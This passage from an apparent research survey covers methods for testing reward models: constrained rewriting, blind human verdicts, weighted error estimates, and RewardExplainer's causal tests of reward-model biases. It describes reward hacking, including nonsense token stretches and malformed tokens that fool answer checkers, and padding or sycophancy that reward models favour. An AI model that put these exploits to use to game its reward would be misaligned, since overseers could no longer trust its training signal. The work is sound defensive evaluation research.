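Rewriting and policy training need constraints to keep the text plausible. One option is to limit where the rewriter makes changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model quote the words that show a particular behaviour, then tells the rewriter to change the text there. When the edits removed a behaviour, GPT-4.1-mini rated them 9.19 out of 10 for changing nothing else, compared with 8.43 for edits made from a plain instruction.

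*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses paraphrase as the constraint. It starts with pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and rewrites a response, for up to 15 rounds, to reverse the ranking without changing the meaning. The original human label still applies if the rewrite hasn't made the response clearer or more awkward, which people should check on a sample.

For a trained policy, a tester could require a minimum average log-probability per token under an ordinary language model $\pi_0$:

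$$\frac{1}{n}\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\ge t$$

The threshold $t$ might be the value that 95% of ordinary responses exceed. But an average log-probability can hide a short stretch of nonsense. In a response of 300 tokens, ten tokens with a log-probability of −12 instead of −1 lower the average by only 0.37. Adv-RM found responses of this kind, so the test should also set a minimum for the least probable stretch of each response. A probability limit still can't guarantee that a response makes sense, as the word-level search for garbled sentences showed.

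Such limits also exclude some real failures. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which empty characters and malformed tokens exposed errors in models that check answers. A policy could produce the same kinds of input during training. If a reward model will be used for training, its testers should therefore also run an unconstrained search and report those results separately.

### Human verdicts and random controls

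Readers should see the prompt, then the two responses in random order, without the scores or any hint of how the pair was chosen. They should also be able to call a tie, which PMDC's judge could not. Suppose readers see no difference in 40% of the pairs and agree with A on 75% of the rest. If a forced choice splits the ties evenly, A wins 65% of all pairs, which looks like a slight advantage across all pairs. Wang and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which would also give 65%, so testers should report the number of ties separately.

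Ten pairs per contest is a small sample. If two evaluators were equally likely to win each pair, a result at least as lopsided as 8–2 would occur 11% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 9–1 would occur 2% of the time. With 30 decisive pairs, a result at least as lopsided as 21–9 would occur only 4% of the time. The pairs should come from different prompts and show different problems, so that one fault isn't counted many times.

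The selected pairs need two random control samples, mixed in so that readers cannot recognize them. One comes from the pairs on which the evaluators disagree and can show whether choosing extreme cases favours one evaluator. The other comes from the whole pool and can reveal errors that the evaluators share.

### Why selected cases give the wrong error rate

If a search picks the 50 most suspicious of 10,000 pairs, the evaluator might be wrong on all 50 whether the pool contains 80 errors or 2,000. The share of errors among the selected pairs is therefore a poor estimate of how often the evaluator fails.

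A tester can correct for selection if chance plays a known part in it. Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs and two evaluators disagree on 100 of them. The tester draws 50 of the disputed pairs and 50 of the other 900 at random. Readers find that evaluator A is wrong on 20 of the disputed pairs and 2 of the others, or 22% of the sample. But each disputed pair in the sample stands for 2 in the pool and each of the others for 18, so the estimated error rate is

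$$\frac{20\times2+2\times18}{1000}=7.6\%$$

*Active Testing* (2021) uses this principle to choose test items one at a time. The probabilities can change after each verdict, so the weights are more complicated. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, give the weight of the $k$th of $K$ items drawn from a pool of $N$ as

$$V_k=1+\frac{N-K}{N-k}\left(\frac{1}{(N-k+1)\,Q_k}-1\right)$$

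where $Q_k$ is the probability with which the tester picked that item. If all remaining items are equally likely, the weight is 1. On the first of 100 draws from 1,000 pairs, a pair with five times the average chance gets a weight of 0.28. Averaging the weighted errors gives an unbiased estimate.

Every remaining item must have some chance of selection. PMDC selects only the pairs with the largest differences, so no weighting can turn its results into an error rate for the pool. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues avoid this problem by mixing in a small chance of picking any item at random.

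They also show how verdicts that are easy to collect can make the estimate more precise. For example, an LLM judge could assess the whole pool while people assess a sample. Suppose the judge finds A wrong on 6% of the pool but 9% of the weighted sample. The sample then probably contains too many difficult pairs. If people find A wrong on 11% of the weighted sample, the simplest version of the method subtracts the judge's three-point gap, which gives an estimate of 8%. The judge's errors don't bias the result, because people's verdicts still determine the average. If the judge's and people's estimates from the sample have a correlation of 0.8, the best adjustment cuts the variance by 64%.

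These researchers tested the method on tabular data and image classification. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) apply related methods to language models, but using them for disagreements between reward models is still a proposal. Even an unbiased estimate describes only the pool, not what a policy may write later in training.

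### Confirming each fault on fresh cases

A search that tries many candidates will find some that look bad by luck. *Where World Models Break* (2026) deals with this in tests of world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. After the search ends, it reruns the failures with new random seeds and nearby inputs. For a reward model, the equivalent would be new prompts on the same topic and new responses with the suspected flaw.

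After their search, Wang and colleagues similarly tested the surviving features on new prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies. They multiplied each p-value by the number of features tested, a standard correction for multiple tests. Seventeen features passed. On a further set of unseen prompts, only ten of these were both significantly favored by the reward model and significantly disfavored by the judge. The last test was stricter, so the other seven may not all have passed the earlier one by luck, but a tester who had stopped there would have reported them as faults too.

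### From a single case to a tested cause

A confirmed failure still needs an explanation. He and colleagues give an example in which a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B compares two solutions to $2v-24+26=0$. One response works through numbered steps to reach $v=24$ and scores 4.8. The other states $v=4$ and scores 2.4. Both are wrong, since $v=-1$. The obvious guess is that the reward model likes visible working, and their method, RewardExplainer, tests guesses of this kind:

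1. A language model, the explainer, reads both responses and proposes a cause, such as "provides a step-by-step explanation".
2. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
3. The reward model scores the edited responses. The cause passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
4. The explainer trains on causes that passed and causes that failed, so that it proposes better ones for new pairs.

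In the equation example, adding steps raised the score by 1.3 and removing them lowered it by 3.6. On 300 new pairs, with three proposed causes each, 38–48% of RewardExplainer's causes passed both tests, depending on the models used, compared with 35–38% of GPT-4o's and 19–23% of those from an older method with a fixed list of features. Most plausible explanations failed. Independent random changes in score would pass both tests at most a quarter of the time.

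An edit can also change more than the trait being tested. One chatbot gave a muddled answer to "Why can cattle fly?" that scored 0.3. To test whether the reward model gave higher scores to direct answers, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose to 3.0. But the new sentence also corrected the answer, so the rise may have little to do with directness.

Not every tested cause is a fault, since a good reward model should score direct and correct answers higher. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues derived six suspected faults, including padding, repeating the user's details and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. They used GPT-5.5 to help decide which causes belonged on the list. Wang and colleagues' rule is stricter because a judge must also count the feature against a response when comparing the edited responses. Blind human readers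 could make that comparison for the most important causes.

RewardExplainer edits responses to explain one reward model at a time. In a separation test, both evaluators could score the same edited responses. If adding steps to a response raised one evaluator's score and left the other's unchanged, the tester would have found a likely cause of their disagreement. This is a proposal, but it needs no new tools.

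He and colleagues also used the suspected faults to retrain reward models. They added each behaviour to responses that people had rejected and trained the model to keep preferring the better response. As a control, they retrained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
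|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement in every row. The targeted data made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, a test of known biases, where RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 69.0 to 70.1 with ordinary data and to 74.5 with targeted data. Some named faults may be harder to fix. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five strong reward models, and that a simple correction to a model's internal representations fixed some failures but not others.
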